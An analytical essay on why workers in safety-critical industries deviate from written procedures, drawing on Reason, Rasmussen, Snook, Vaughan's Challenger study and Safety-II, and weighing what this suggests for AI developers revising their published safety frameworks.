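# Unworkable Procedures and Routine Rule Violation: What Safety-Critical Industries Suggest for AI Safety Frameworks

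## The claim that impractical rules get ignored, and the terms it uses

Workers in aviation, nuclear power, oil refining, railways and hospitals routinely depart from written procedures, usually without harm. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether this happens because the workers are careless or because the procedures do not fit the work. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence because companies that build advanced AI models have published safety rules for their own conduct, and some have begun to rewrite them, in places asking less of themselves than before. The industrial record can be read as support for the rewriting, on the ground that people ignore rules they cannot follow, or as support for holding the companies to what they wrote.

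Years of using vibrating tools such as pneumatic drills and saws can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition. British law limits a worker's daily exposure, and gangs at one road-maintenance company had to record their time on the tools. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnography of the gangs, describes men who estimated the figure at the end of the day and worked past the limit because they would otherwise have had to leave jobs unfinished. Managers ignored this, since strict compliance would have meant rescheduling the work or rostering the gangs differently. One foreman ran a chainsaw long enough to bring a late tree-clearing contract back on target, and developed white finger. Nobody had told him to exceed the limit, but his managers congratulated him on catching up, even though the site had only one saw operator and he reckoned the output would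 have needed "a coach load" of them.

The argument that grows out of cases like this has four premises, the last of which is really a recommendation:

1. Some written commitments are unworkable, meaning that the people bound by them cannot follow them with the time, tools and knowledge they have.
2. People break unworkable rules, and before long they break them routinely.
3. When nobody acknowledges the breach, it hides the risk from anyone who relies on the paperwork, and it weakens the other rules.
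4. The honest course is therefore to revise the rule openly.

The first two have a plausible mechanism, which the psychologist James Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, traces to how rule-writers respond to accidents. After each accident they ban whatever action played a part in it, so the range of allowed actions shrinks as a technology matures. If the range of actions workers need to finish the job on time and on budget does not shrink too, at some point the job requires something the rules forbid. British railway unions used this gap for years. Crews "worked to rule", taking every break they were due and observing every requirement, and trains ended the day scattered across the country.

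Reason also reports a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Only 58 per cent said they had the procedures open in front of them while doing a job, and 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers relied on informal "black books" that workers wrote and handed down. These figures support the argument less strongly than they appear to, because Reason got them through personal communication and only one of the four reasons workers gave for not using the formal procedures was that the job would not get done if they followed the text to the letter. The others were that they did not know the procedure existed, assumed they knew what was in it, or preferred to rely on their own skill.

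The third premise rests on even thinner evidence. Iszatt-White found that tolerated breaches diluted the company's safety message and that workers saw them as a sign of double standards. One thought the safety rules existed to protect the company against compensation claims. These findings concern attitudes, and she did not measure whether the men went on to break sound rules more often. The fourth premise assumes that revising the text is a better remedy than supplying more saw operators.

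### The rival conclusion

Someone can accept that routine violation is common and dangerous and still conclude that organisations should respond with enforcement. On this view, people break rules mostly because it is easier and nothing happens when they do. They benefit at once, while the harm is remote and usually falls on someone else or on nobody. A worker's complaint that a rule is impractical is then poor evidence about the rule, because he would say the same about any rule that slowed him down. Revising a rule because people break it rewards the violations, and the looser rule becomes the starting point for the next round of complaints. Safety rules are supposed to be followed even when that is burdensome, so the organisation should watch for violations, penalise them, and give people the means to comply.

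Evidence from the road gangs also supports this view. Asked about vibration, men told Iszatt-White that they had done the job for twenty years without trouble. But vibration gives no feedback until the damage is done, and she concludes that safety from such slow hazards may require workers to suspend their own judgement and trust the rule. Reason, who does not favour punishment, likewise says that habitual corner-cutting flourishes where an organisation rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance.

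Reason reports a 1996 study by Verschuur, Hudson and Parker of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, which gives evidence against the enforcement view. A model based on the assumption that people violate rules unless supervisors catch and punish them accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in violations. A model with four other factors accounted for 64 per cent: whether workers expected to violate rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work another way, how competent they felt, and how well the work had been planned. Adding the punishment factors raised this only to 67 per cent. Reason concludes that detection and punishment yield marginal gains.

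The result is less decisive than that. The first factor is the worker's own estimate of how likely he is to violate, which is close to the outcome it is used to predict. And if supervision varied little between operators, it could not explain differences between them, even if it strongly affected them all. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of 254 publications, takes the more moderate position that managers tend to punish because they take selfishness to be the main motive, that discipline is often ineffective, and that no single response suits every kind of rule breaking.

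### Deviation, violation and waiver

A deviation is any departure from a written rule or procedure, deliberate or not, permitted or not. A violation is a deliberate deviation made without permission. It need not be malicious or unsafe. When the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform exploded in July 1988, the emergency procedure required the crew to go to the galley area near the top, directly in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied died. A group of divers disobeyed, climbed down and reached a rescue boat.

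Gill's narrower definition leaves out breaches of rules that nobody enforces, which the sociologist Alvin Gouldner called "mock rules" in 1954. That makes sense for a study of individual motives, but the wider definition suits the four-premise argument better, because that argument is largely about unenforced rules such as the vibration limit.

A waiver is recorded permission, given by someone with the authority, to depart from a stated rule within stated limits. The road company once required hard hats on every site, including for workers who ran across three lanes of live motorway carrying a sign. One construction manager thought this ridiculous, since a man might end up chasing his hat through the traffic. The company later replaced the blanket requirement with local "dispensations", though workers were still telling Iszatt-White the hard-hat story after the rule had gone. Working on the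 carriageway without a hat was a violation before the change and a permitted deviation after it, because someone with authority had considered the risk and accepted it.

### Reason's four kinds of violation

Reason sorts violations by what drives them. Routine violations follow the path of least effort. In his example, walkers in a city park wear a muddy track across the grass between the bus stop and the underground station instead of using the paths the architect laid out. Optimising violations serve a private goal such as excitement or relief from boredom. For example, a ship's officer on a dull voyage steers close to an oncoming vessel to show off his handling, a habit that contributed to several collisions.

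Situational violations occur when working conditions make a rule hard to follow. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. On some wagons, though, the shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact. To couple those wagons at that moment, the shunter had to be standing between them despite the rule. In British Rail's last years, a number of shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers. Reason adds that the violation alone did not kill them; they died because they also made an error while standing where an error could be fatal.

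Exceptional violations happen in circumstances that training and procedures did not cover. At Chernobyl in 1986, after the reactor's power had fallen below 25 per cent, the operators shut down one safety system after another to complete an electrical test, apparently without understanding the physics of the reactor in that state.

The boundaries between these kinds of violation are not sharp. Reason also treats Chernobyl as a case in which the task itself made violations inevitable, since the test plan called for disconnecting the emergency core cooling. More important for the argument, he describes how one kind turns into another. Workers first break a rule because they must, then notice that the forbidden way is easier, and it becomes a habit. The second premise therefore needs a broader sense of "routine violation" than Reason's, one that covers any violation that has become the normal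 way a group does the task, whatever started it. An outsider who sees the habit later may not be able to tell whether the rule was impossible to follow or just irritating.

### Unworkable and costly

The most important distinction in the debate is between unworkable rules and costly ones. A rule is unworkable when the people bound by it cannot follow it with the time, tools and knowledge they have. It is costly when they could follow it but would rather avoid the burden. *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, draws a similar line between violations that save time or effort and those caused by constraints in the work itself.

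The short shackle made British Rail's rule unworkable for the shunter. By contrast, drivers leaving the road company's depot only mimed fastening their seat belts when they reached the security check, though nothing prevented them from fastening them. It would be absurd to treat that breach as proof that the seat-belt rule needed revising. The first premise does not apply to a rule that is merely burdensome, and the rival conclusion becomes much stronger, because revising the rule simply excuses people from the burden. Reason would still resist the penalties. He compares violating to a balance sheet of perceived benefits and drawbacks, and he would work on the benefits instead, by making the compliant way the quickest and most efficient way to do the job.

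Many real cases fall between the two because a rule can be unworkable for the worker but costly for the organisation. For the foreman with one chainsaw operator and a late contract, the vibration limit was close to unworkable. The company could have met it at a cost by training more operators, which the foreman later pushed for. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) drew on 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards to compare medicines work "as done" with the work as imagined in policies. Staff were supposed to keep medicines in secure storage, but they often had to hunt for whoever held the keys, and everyone had a story about a late dose. Some nurses carried ampoules in their uniform pockets. A nurse cannot get another set of keys or a bigger storeroom in the middle of a shift, but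 the hospital could pay for them.

So whether a rule is unworkable depends on who is bound by it and who controls the resources. Many unworkable rules are costly ones that someone senior in the organisation has declined to pay for. Others would be unworkable on any budget because they require knowledge that nobody yet has.

### What an AI safety framework is

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will apply. Its central element is the threshold, a level of capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and applied it to a model named Astra on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported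 that the model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it could discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction between stages. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards.

Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Anthropic appoints a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance, gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations, and has a third party check once a year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its policy with a substantially different version 3.0, which dropped, among other things, a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI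 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. Outsiders still have a growing stake in these frameworks, since eleven other companies had followed Anthropic by the spring of 2026 and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on the frameworks.

The clearest statement of the four-premise argument's conclusion for AI comes from Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they think it "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed". They do not appeal to aviation or nuclear power, but they relay Anthropic's point, similar to the timesheet example, that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing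 so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. The public could therefore have received a misleading picture of the risk.

They hold this view "on balance". Their first reaction was rather negative, and several of their worries support the opposite conclusion. The pause commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, so dropping it makes such a release more likely. Other companies may copy the looser rules but not the new reporting that Anthropic added to compensate. And Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they call "grading its own homework". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is blunter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the company abandoned many earlier commitments and asks how far it broke its promises in doing so.

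The argument depends most on the distinction between unworkable rules and costly ones, and Anthropic gives reasons of both kinds. Williams and Freund report the company's conclusion that meeting some commitments on its own would be prohibitively costly, mainly because competitors would pull ahead. They also report a claim by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, that no one can currently meet the strictest security standards under discussion for protecting a model from theft. If Karnofsky is right, those standards are unworkable, whereas the commitments in the first reason are only very costly.

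## How deviations become normal: migration, practical drift and Challenger

Reason's account of how a forced violation becomes a habit can explain the behaviour of a shunter or a road gang, but not why a whole organisation's practice moves steadily away from the written procedure and towards danger without anyone choosing this. Safety researchers call this movement procedural drift. The best-known accounts of it are by a Danish engineer, a US Army officer and an American sociologist, who differ over how much rule-breaking drift involves.

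### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that no instruction fully settles how to do a job. Procedure writers usually think about one task at a time, while workers have several under way and face local conditions the writers could not foresee, so workers have to fill in what the instructions leave open. He writes that people therefore practically never follow rules to the letter, and cites studies that repeatedly found nuclear plant operators modifying their instructions.

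Rasmussen then pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Past one edge, the work costs so much that the business fails. Past another, the workload is more than people will accept. The third edge is the limit of safe performance. Inside the space, people vary what they do from day to day, which he compares to Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles.

Random variation in how people work lets them discover which ways are cheaper and which are easier. Managers reward the cheaper ways, which pushes practice away from economic failure, and workers keep the easier ways, which pushes it away from overload. Together, these pressures turn random variation into migration towards the limit of safety, because nobody is pushing practice back from that limit. If someone crosses it and cannot get back, an accident follows.

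People fail to notice these deviations partly because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. When someone breaches one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. The danger of a shortcut therefore depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining layers, which the person taking it usually cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, after a series of decisions that each made sense to the people who made them. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had overloaded their vehicles and the ferry had carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Separately, managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure.

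After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone did. Punishing that person leaves the pressures in place, and without that violation some other ordinary variation would probably have triggered the accident later. Rasmussen also doubts the usual remedies, because people tend to use up an extra safety margin and a safety campaign works only while it is as strong as the pressures it opposes. He would rather make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

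The model is plausible, but Rasmussen supports it mainly with court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such reports leave out organisations that drifted and then pulled back, so they cannot show how often drift ends in an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reported that a computer simulation of the model reproduced the behaviour he had described. The simulation shows that the pressures he named are enough in principle to produce drift, but it is not independent evidence that real workplaces behave this way. Counts of deviations in airline cockpits are better evidence of that.

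### Practical drift and the Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Both flights were part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish areas and enforced a no-fly zone. An AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was supervising both.

On paper, the system should have prevented this. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*, a senior officer told reporters that a meeting the day before should have given the crews each other's altitudes, times and radio frequencies. Asked whether the meeting had taken place, he said that "as a matter of routine" it was safe to assume so.

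The helicopters had never been fully part of that system. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the Black Hawk unit did not count as part of the operation, so the staff did not try to include its missions in the daily air tasking order, which lists who is flying where. No one had set up a procedure for telling the air commanders about the missions either. On the night of 13 April, the helicopters' commanding colonel telephoned the staff officer responsible and told him about the next day's flight, but the information apparently went no further.

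The next morning the F-15s were sweeping the same airspace for hostile aircraft. The National Interest's *Tragedy* reports that the AWACS controller gave the fighter pilots no details of the helicopter flight because the tasking order contained none. The pilots picked up two radar contacts and could not identify them electronically. They reported this to the AWACS crew twice, according to TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*. The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not warn the pilots, who took the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24s and fired.

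In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook explains the shootdown by what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In his account, planners write rules for units that depend closely on one another. Most of the time the units work separately, so each adapts the rules to its own work, and this does no harm. But each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules. When the units do have to depend on one another, within minutes, their adapted habits do not fit together. The officer who assumed that the meeting had taken place was, even after the event, assuming that others had followed the written rules.

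Unlike Rasmussen's migration, this does not require anyone to be cutting costs or working near a limit. The colonel's telephone call was a sensible way to tell the people he dealt with, but it failed because the fighter pilots relied on a document that did not include what he had said.

Drift explains only part of the case. Part of the trouble was that there was no written procedure for reporting the helicopters, so the crews had none to drift from. The AWACS crew's silence may also have been a mistake by people who had the information. Snook would reply that almost two years of investigation had found no culprit, and that the one officer the Air Force court-martialed was acquitted.

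### What a clean record proves

In both accounts, people carry on because nothing has gone wrong. The arithmetic below estimates how much that should reassure them, using illustrative numbers that come from none of these authors.

Suppose a shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 uses on average, and a crew has used it 200 times. The chance that the crew has had no accidents is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent. If the shortcut causes an accident only once in 10,000 uses, the chance is about 98 per cent. The crew will most likely have an accident-free record in either case, even though the first shortcut is ten times as dangerous.

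Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after 200 uses without an accident, put the probability of the lower rate at about 54 per cent. It would take roughly 3,000 accident-free uses before the chance of such a run at the higher rate fell below 5 per cent. Few work gangs or flight crews will repeat one shortcut that often, though a whole industry might.

People treat the record as much stronger evidence than this, as did the road workers who told Iszatt-White that they had used vibrating tools for twenty years without trouble. The calculation also favours them by assuming that the risk per use stays the same. If other people are weakening the other defences, as in Rasmussen's model, the next use is more dangerous than the last 200 were, and the old record is even weaker evidence.

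### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The cause lay in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

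The earliest warning came from a 1977 test, in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. This could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommended a redesign, but Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced what happened next, flight by flight.

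In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Late in 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring could not be relied on once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose single failure could destroy the shuttle. The joint therefore did not meet a programme requirement that such systems be able to survive one failure. NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, days before the sixth flight.

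Gas damaged two more rings in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Based on this margin of about 5 per cent, the reviewers agreed to keep flying and accept some erosion. NASA, which had not expected any erosion before, now had a figure for how much it would tolerate.

The damage soon went beyond it. After a launch in January 1985, with the joints at 53°F, engineers found soot behind primary rings and, for the first time in flight, heat damage to a backup ring. Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". In June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had probably never sealed. The backup ring had held, but the gas had begun to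 erode it too.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by placing a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last, and said he had waived it for that one too. He reasoned that during the old leak check, at 100 pounds per square inch, putty in the joint had hidden a ring that was not sealing, and that a check at 200 would expose it. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the nozzle check from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage or leakage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Both Thiokol and NASA knew of the link. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why anyone still trusted the erosion analysis for the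 other joints if it had been so wrong for the nozzle joint.

The evening before the launch, with 22°F forecast overnight, Thiokol recommended against flying, which it had never done before. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by an aviation safety consultancy, points out that Thiokol's engineers made the case with the same data they had earlier used to support launches. NASA's managers objected to the inconsistency. Thiokol's senior managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and reversed the recommendation.

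The discussion that night compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The full set of flights did show a pattern. By the Commission's count, rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. NASA therefore had better evidence than the crew in the arithmetic above, because it had recovered the boosters and measured the damage, which gave a warning that the record of safe returns did not.

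### Whether NASA broke its rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. The phrase has since spread to hospitals, airlines and software teams, where it usually means habitual rule-breaking. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, describes it as deviations from safety protocols becoming ingrained in an organisation. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, adds that it is not about rule-breaking as such, though his example is of skipped checklists, each making the next easier to skip.

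Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she first studied Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules. She checked the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report against NASA's own procedures and found actions "completely in accordance with NASA rules". She dropped the hypothesis and spent years reconstructing the decisions from 1977 onwards.

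The "deviance" in her phrase refers first of all to the O-rings, which deviated from what the design predicted. Each time the engineers found damage, they identified it as a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analysed it, officially accepted the risk and went ahead with the next flight. That flight's success then became a precedent for the next decision, so the accepted amount of damage grew without anyone having to ignore a procedure.

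Several practices that looked scandalous to the Commission were standard NASA procedure in Vaughan's account. The physicist Richard Feynman was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the words on charts for other shuttle parts too, because NASA required engineers to state whether the risk remaining after all precautions was acceptable. A NASA waiver was a signed document that permitted an exception after extra review, and a launch constraint existed to force that review, but the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

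Vaughan concludes that conformity caused the disaster. In her account, the reviews did not stop the slide partly because managers and engineers had learned to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal work. The agency's structure also hid how serious the problem was. The lowest level of review had thick packages of charts and a day of argument, while the top level had two pages and ten minutes.

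Vaughan's claim that no rules were violated goes further than the record allows. NASA required Marshall to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, and the Commission found that it did not. The Commission also found that in January 1986, days before the launch, staff wrongly recorded the O-ring problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's final reviews. The Thiokol engineer who had asked for the closure while his team was still looking for a fix gave his reason as "Because I was asked to do it."

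Even the waivers are open to question. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stayed in force until someone had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy's stated test was weaker: whether the damage was within previous experience. Vaughan would reply that insiders shared his understanding of the rule, and her documents support that. Practice had still moved away from the written rule, much as Snook would expect.

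Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, objected to Vaughan's interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." She reads his 1985 warning of catastrophe as routine language, because NASA officially classed the possible failure of over 700 parts as catastrophic. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine language. Vaughan is probably right that most of the people involved thought they were following procedure, but she is less convincing when she implies that nobody saw the danger clearly.

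Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers mostly followed their rules, holding the reviews, doing the analysis and signing the forms. Challenger is therefore weak evidence that people ignore unworkable rules, but much stronger evidence that a formal process can itself come to accept danger. This is a problem for anyone who expects openly revising rules to be safer than quietly breaking them. NASA put its exceptions in writing, which made each one look properly examined. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Vaughan saw the same gradual acceptance of danger, this time from foam debris.

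### A bad rule, or pressure on a good one

Drift can start from a defect in the rule or from pressure on people who could otherwise follow it. One way to tell which is to ask whether the same workers could have followed the same rule with ample time and staff. British Rail's shunters would still have had to stand between some wagons, so their rule was defective. The road gangs would have kept to the vibration limit if the company had given them enough trained saw operators, so the cause was pressure. The Black Hawk case is mostly a defect, since more time would not have added the helicopters to the tasking order that omitted them.

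Rewriting a defective rule can bring it back in line with practice. Loosening a sound rule that is under pressure does not remove the pressure, and if Rasmussen is right, practice will start to move away from the new rule too. This happened with the O-ring limit. NASA first expected no erosion, then tolerated it because a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. By the time of the hearings, Mulloy was citing tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

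NASA's requirement for a working backup was a sound rule under pressure. It was burdensome but workable, because engineers knew of ways to meet it. In August 1985 Thiokol sent NASA 43 design ideas for the joints between segments and 20 for the nozzle joint. The team working on them had eight to ten engineers, who complained that the rest of the company was obstructing them. NASA redesigned the joint only after the accident, when it grounded the shuttle for almost three years.

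## The case for fitting rules to the work: Safety-II and Safety Differently

Rasmussen believed that a safety campaign works only while it is as strong as the pressures it opposes. Erik Hollnagel of the University of Southern Denmark and Sidney Dekker of Griffith University in Australia share his view of written instructions and turned it into advice for managers. They want an organisation to find out how people really do a job and change its rules, tools and training accordingly, instead of simply telling people to comply. Hollnagel calls his version Safety-II and Dekker calls his Safety Differently. Neither researcher says that whatever workers do should become the rule.

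### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is the task as rule-writers and managers picture it, and work as done is the task as people carry it out. Work as imagined includes written procedures, a planner's schedule, and an accident investigator's idea of what the crew should have done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s. He argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, because every procedure relies on certain conditions holding. A chip factory can come close by spending enough on controlling its conditions. He thinks this is impossible, and perhaps undesirable, in most other industries, including aviation.

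Distance makes the gap worse. People who write a procedure for strangers at another site get little feedback on how it is working, and get it late, whereas people who plan their own day soon notice when the plan is failing and can change it.

Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the habit of asking why something went wrong, finding a cause and putting the procedure back in force. Safety-II means asking why work usually goes right and trying to make that happen more often. He regrets that companies are often legally required to investigate accidents, while almost nobody investigates a shift that went well. He mainly criticizes the "Zero Accident Vision", a policy of treating every accident as preventable and requiring simple, non-negotiable standards.

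He explicitly rejects both rewriting the rules to match practice and forcing practice to match the rules. Work as done, he says, keeps changing with demands and resources, so a rewritten rule will also stop fitting. He would have managers study what shapes the work and manage those conditions, so that practice varies only within acceptable limits. He leaves open who sets those limits, and that question is most of the problem for anyone deciding whether to keep a particular rule.

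Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. In *Safety III* (2020) she argues that Safety-I is a caricature, since engineers in fields such as aviation and defence have for decades tried to find hazards and design them out before any accident happened. Hollnagel has said that he means Safety-II to complement the older approach. But the Challenger accident shows a danger in emphasising success, since anyone who asked only why earlier shuttle flights had gone right could have credited the backup O-ring and looked no further.

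### Dekker's double bind

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, opposes the view that procedures are the safest known way to do a job and that following them only requires matching the situation to the instruction. On this view, an organisation gets safer by teaching and enforcing its procedures. Supporters could cite a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' departures from basic procedure as the primary factor in almost 100 accidents.

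Dekker objects that such studies look only at accidents, and that safe flights may contain just as many departures from procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of flights that crash contain a departure. If 60 per cent of safe flights contain one too, departures do not help to predict crashes. If only 20 per cent of safe flights do, a flight with a departure is six times as likely to crash as one without.

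So the question is empirical, and some of the evidence goes against him. *The realities of procedure deviance* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the chemical industry, cites an international survey of operators that found a direct correlation between departures from procedures and incidents or near misses. Badly run plants may have more of both, so the correlation does not show that the departures caused the incidents, but it does make it harder to assume that departures are harmless.

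His better argument is about following procedures when something unexpected happens. In 1998 the pilots of an airliner off Nova Scotia smelled burning and soon reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, and the aircraft crashed into the sea near Halifax, killing all 229 people on board.

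Dekker uses the crash to illustrate what he calls a double bind. People who stick to a procedure when the situation calls for something else can cause an accident and be blamed for inflexibility. People who depart from it without fully understanding the situation can also cause an accident, and be blamed for breaking the rules. The crew had to choose without knowing how badly the aircraft was damaged or how much time a change of plan would take.

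The crash is a poor example of the first kind of failure, though, because the captain's caution probably made no difference. Canadian investigators concluded in 2003 that, from the moment the crew first noticed the smell, the aircraft could not have reached Halifax airport before the fire made a safe landing impossible. The firefighters who died at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949 are a better example because, in Dekker's account, they were the ones who followed the rule that they must carry their tools everywhere.

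The double bind explains why Dekker distrusts enforcement. If an organisation threatens people who depart from procedures, they will want more evidence before they do so, and in an emergency they may not have time to gather it. Enforcement therefore reduces bad improvisations but leads more people to follow procedures that don't fit the situation. Loosening the rules has the opposite effect. Only better judgement reduces both kinds of failure, so Dekker wants organisations to train it. His example is "controlled shedding", in which an airline makes a rule in advance about which required tasks its pilots should drop first when they have too much to do.

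He admits that nobody knows much about how to teach people to adapt well, and he says that leeway without training can increase the number of failed adaptations. His argument therefore gives little support to an organisation that only loosens its rules.

Dekker also wants organisations to monitor the gap between procedure and practice, and aircraft maintenance shows why they often miss it. A mechanic may have half an hour to turn round an aircraft with several faults, far from base and without the right parts. When he signs off the job, his supervisor assumes that he followed the procedures, but the mechanic means that he got the job done despite the shortages. If the aircraft flies safely, the supervisor has no reason to ask how the work was done.

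### Two models of rules, and a cycle for managing them

The two views Dekker contrasts have a longer history in safety research. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, a two-part review of work published since 1986, found the same split across psychology, sociology and organisational studies. One model treats rules as limits that experts impose on workers, while the other treats them as know-how that skilled workers build up and adapt to each situation. The table draws on the strengths and weaknesses that Hale and Borys listed for each model.

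| | Limits from above | Expert know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows best how to do the work | Managers and specialists outside the workforce | The workers themselves |
| What a departure means | Someone wrongly thinks he knows better | Someone has met a case the rule did not foresee |
| When the rules change | Rarely, usually after an accident or a major change in the work | All the time |
| Main strengths | Novices get clear steps, and inspectors can check compliance | Rules keep up with the work and allow for exceptions |
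| Main weaknesses | The rule book grows with each exception and loses touch with the work | Outsiders cannot inspect unwritten rules, novices struggle to learn them, and skilled departures look the same as careless ones |

Hale and Borys wanted to keep the strengths of both models, and proposed a cycle in which monitoring and adapting rules is the central activity. In outline it has four steps:

1. The people who will have to follow a rule help to write it.
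2. They and their immediate supervisors regularly and openly discuss how the rule is working.
3. The supervisors take what they learn to the technical, safety and legal experts.
4. The organisation adapts the rule where it needs adapting, and the discussion starts again.

The cycle depends heavily on the supervisor, who has to hear about departures from the rules without punishing people for being candid, and then persuade the experts. The road gang's foreman was the one running the chainsaw past the vibration limit, so he would have had to report himself. Even when a supervisor hears about a departure, someone still has to work out whether the rule or the worker was wrong.

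One recent study offers a way to decide that. In *Performance Analysis Technique*, Ashraf, Jei and colleagues used hard-hat cameras to film workers in a training simulator of an offshore oil platform. The workers had to flush a column attached to a vessel that separates oil, gas and water, so that they could check that the vessel's fluid levels were displayed accurately. The procedure had 16 steps, which workers were supposed to complete and initial one at a time. The video showed workers closing two isolation valves in reverse order and opening a vent valve quickly when the procedure required opening it slowly. It showed no sign of anyone emptying the drained fluid into the tank. The flushing still succeeded without an incident.

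The researchers then linked the steps to the goals they served, from isolating the column to keeping people and equipment safe. The order in which workers closed the two valves affected none of these goals, so the researchers suggested that the company might allow either order. But opening the vent quickly could release pressurised gas onto the worker or damage the valve, so they would keep the rule against it and support it with training, clearer wording or a device that stops workers opening the valve too fast.

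The method is useful because no one could tell the harmless departure from the dangerous one by the outcomes alone. However, the researchers based the verdicts on their own reasoning and demonstrated the method on one task in a simulator. They add that even the swapped valves could become a problem if the habit spread to situations nobody had assessed.

### What happens when nobody runs the cycle

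A squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force gives some idea of what happens without such discussion. For *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, including Dekker, interviewed 12 of the squadron's 55 members about what made their jobs difficult. They collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, and in 30 of them following the rules got in the way of productivity.

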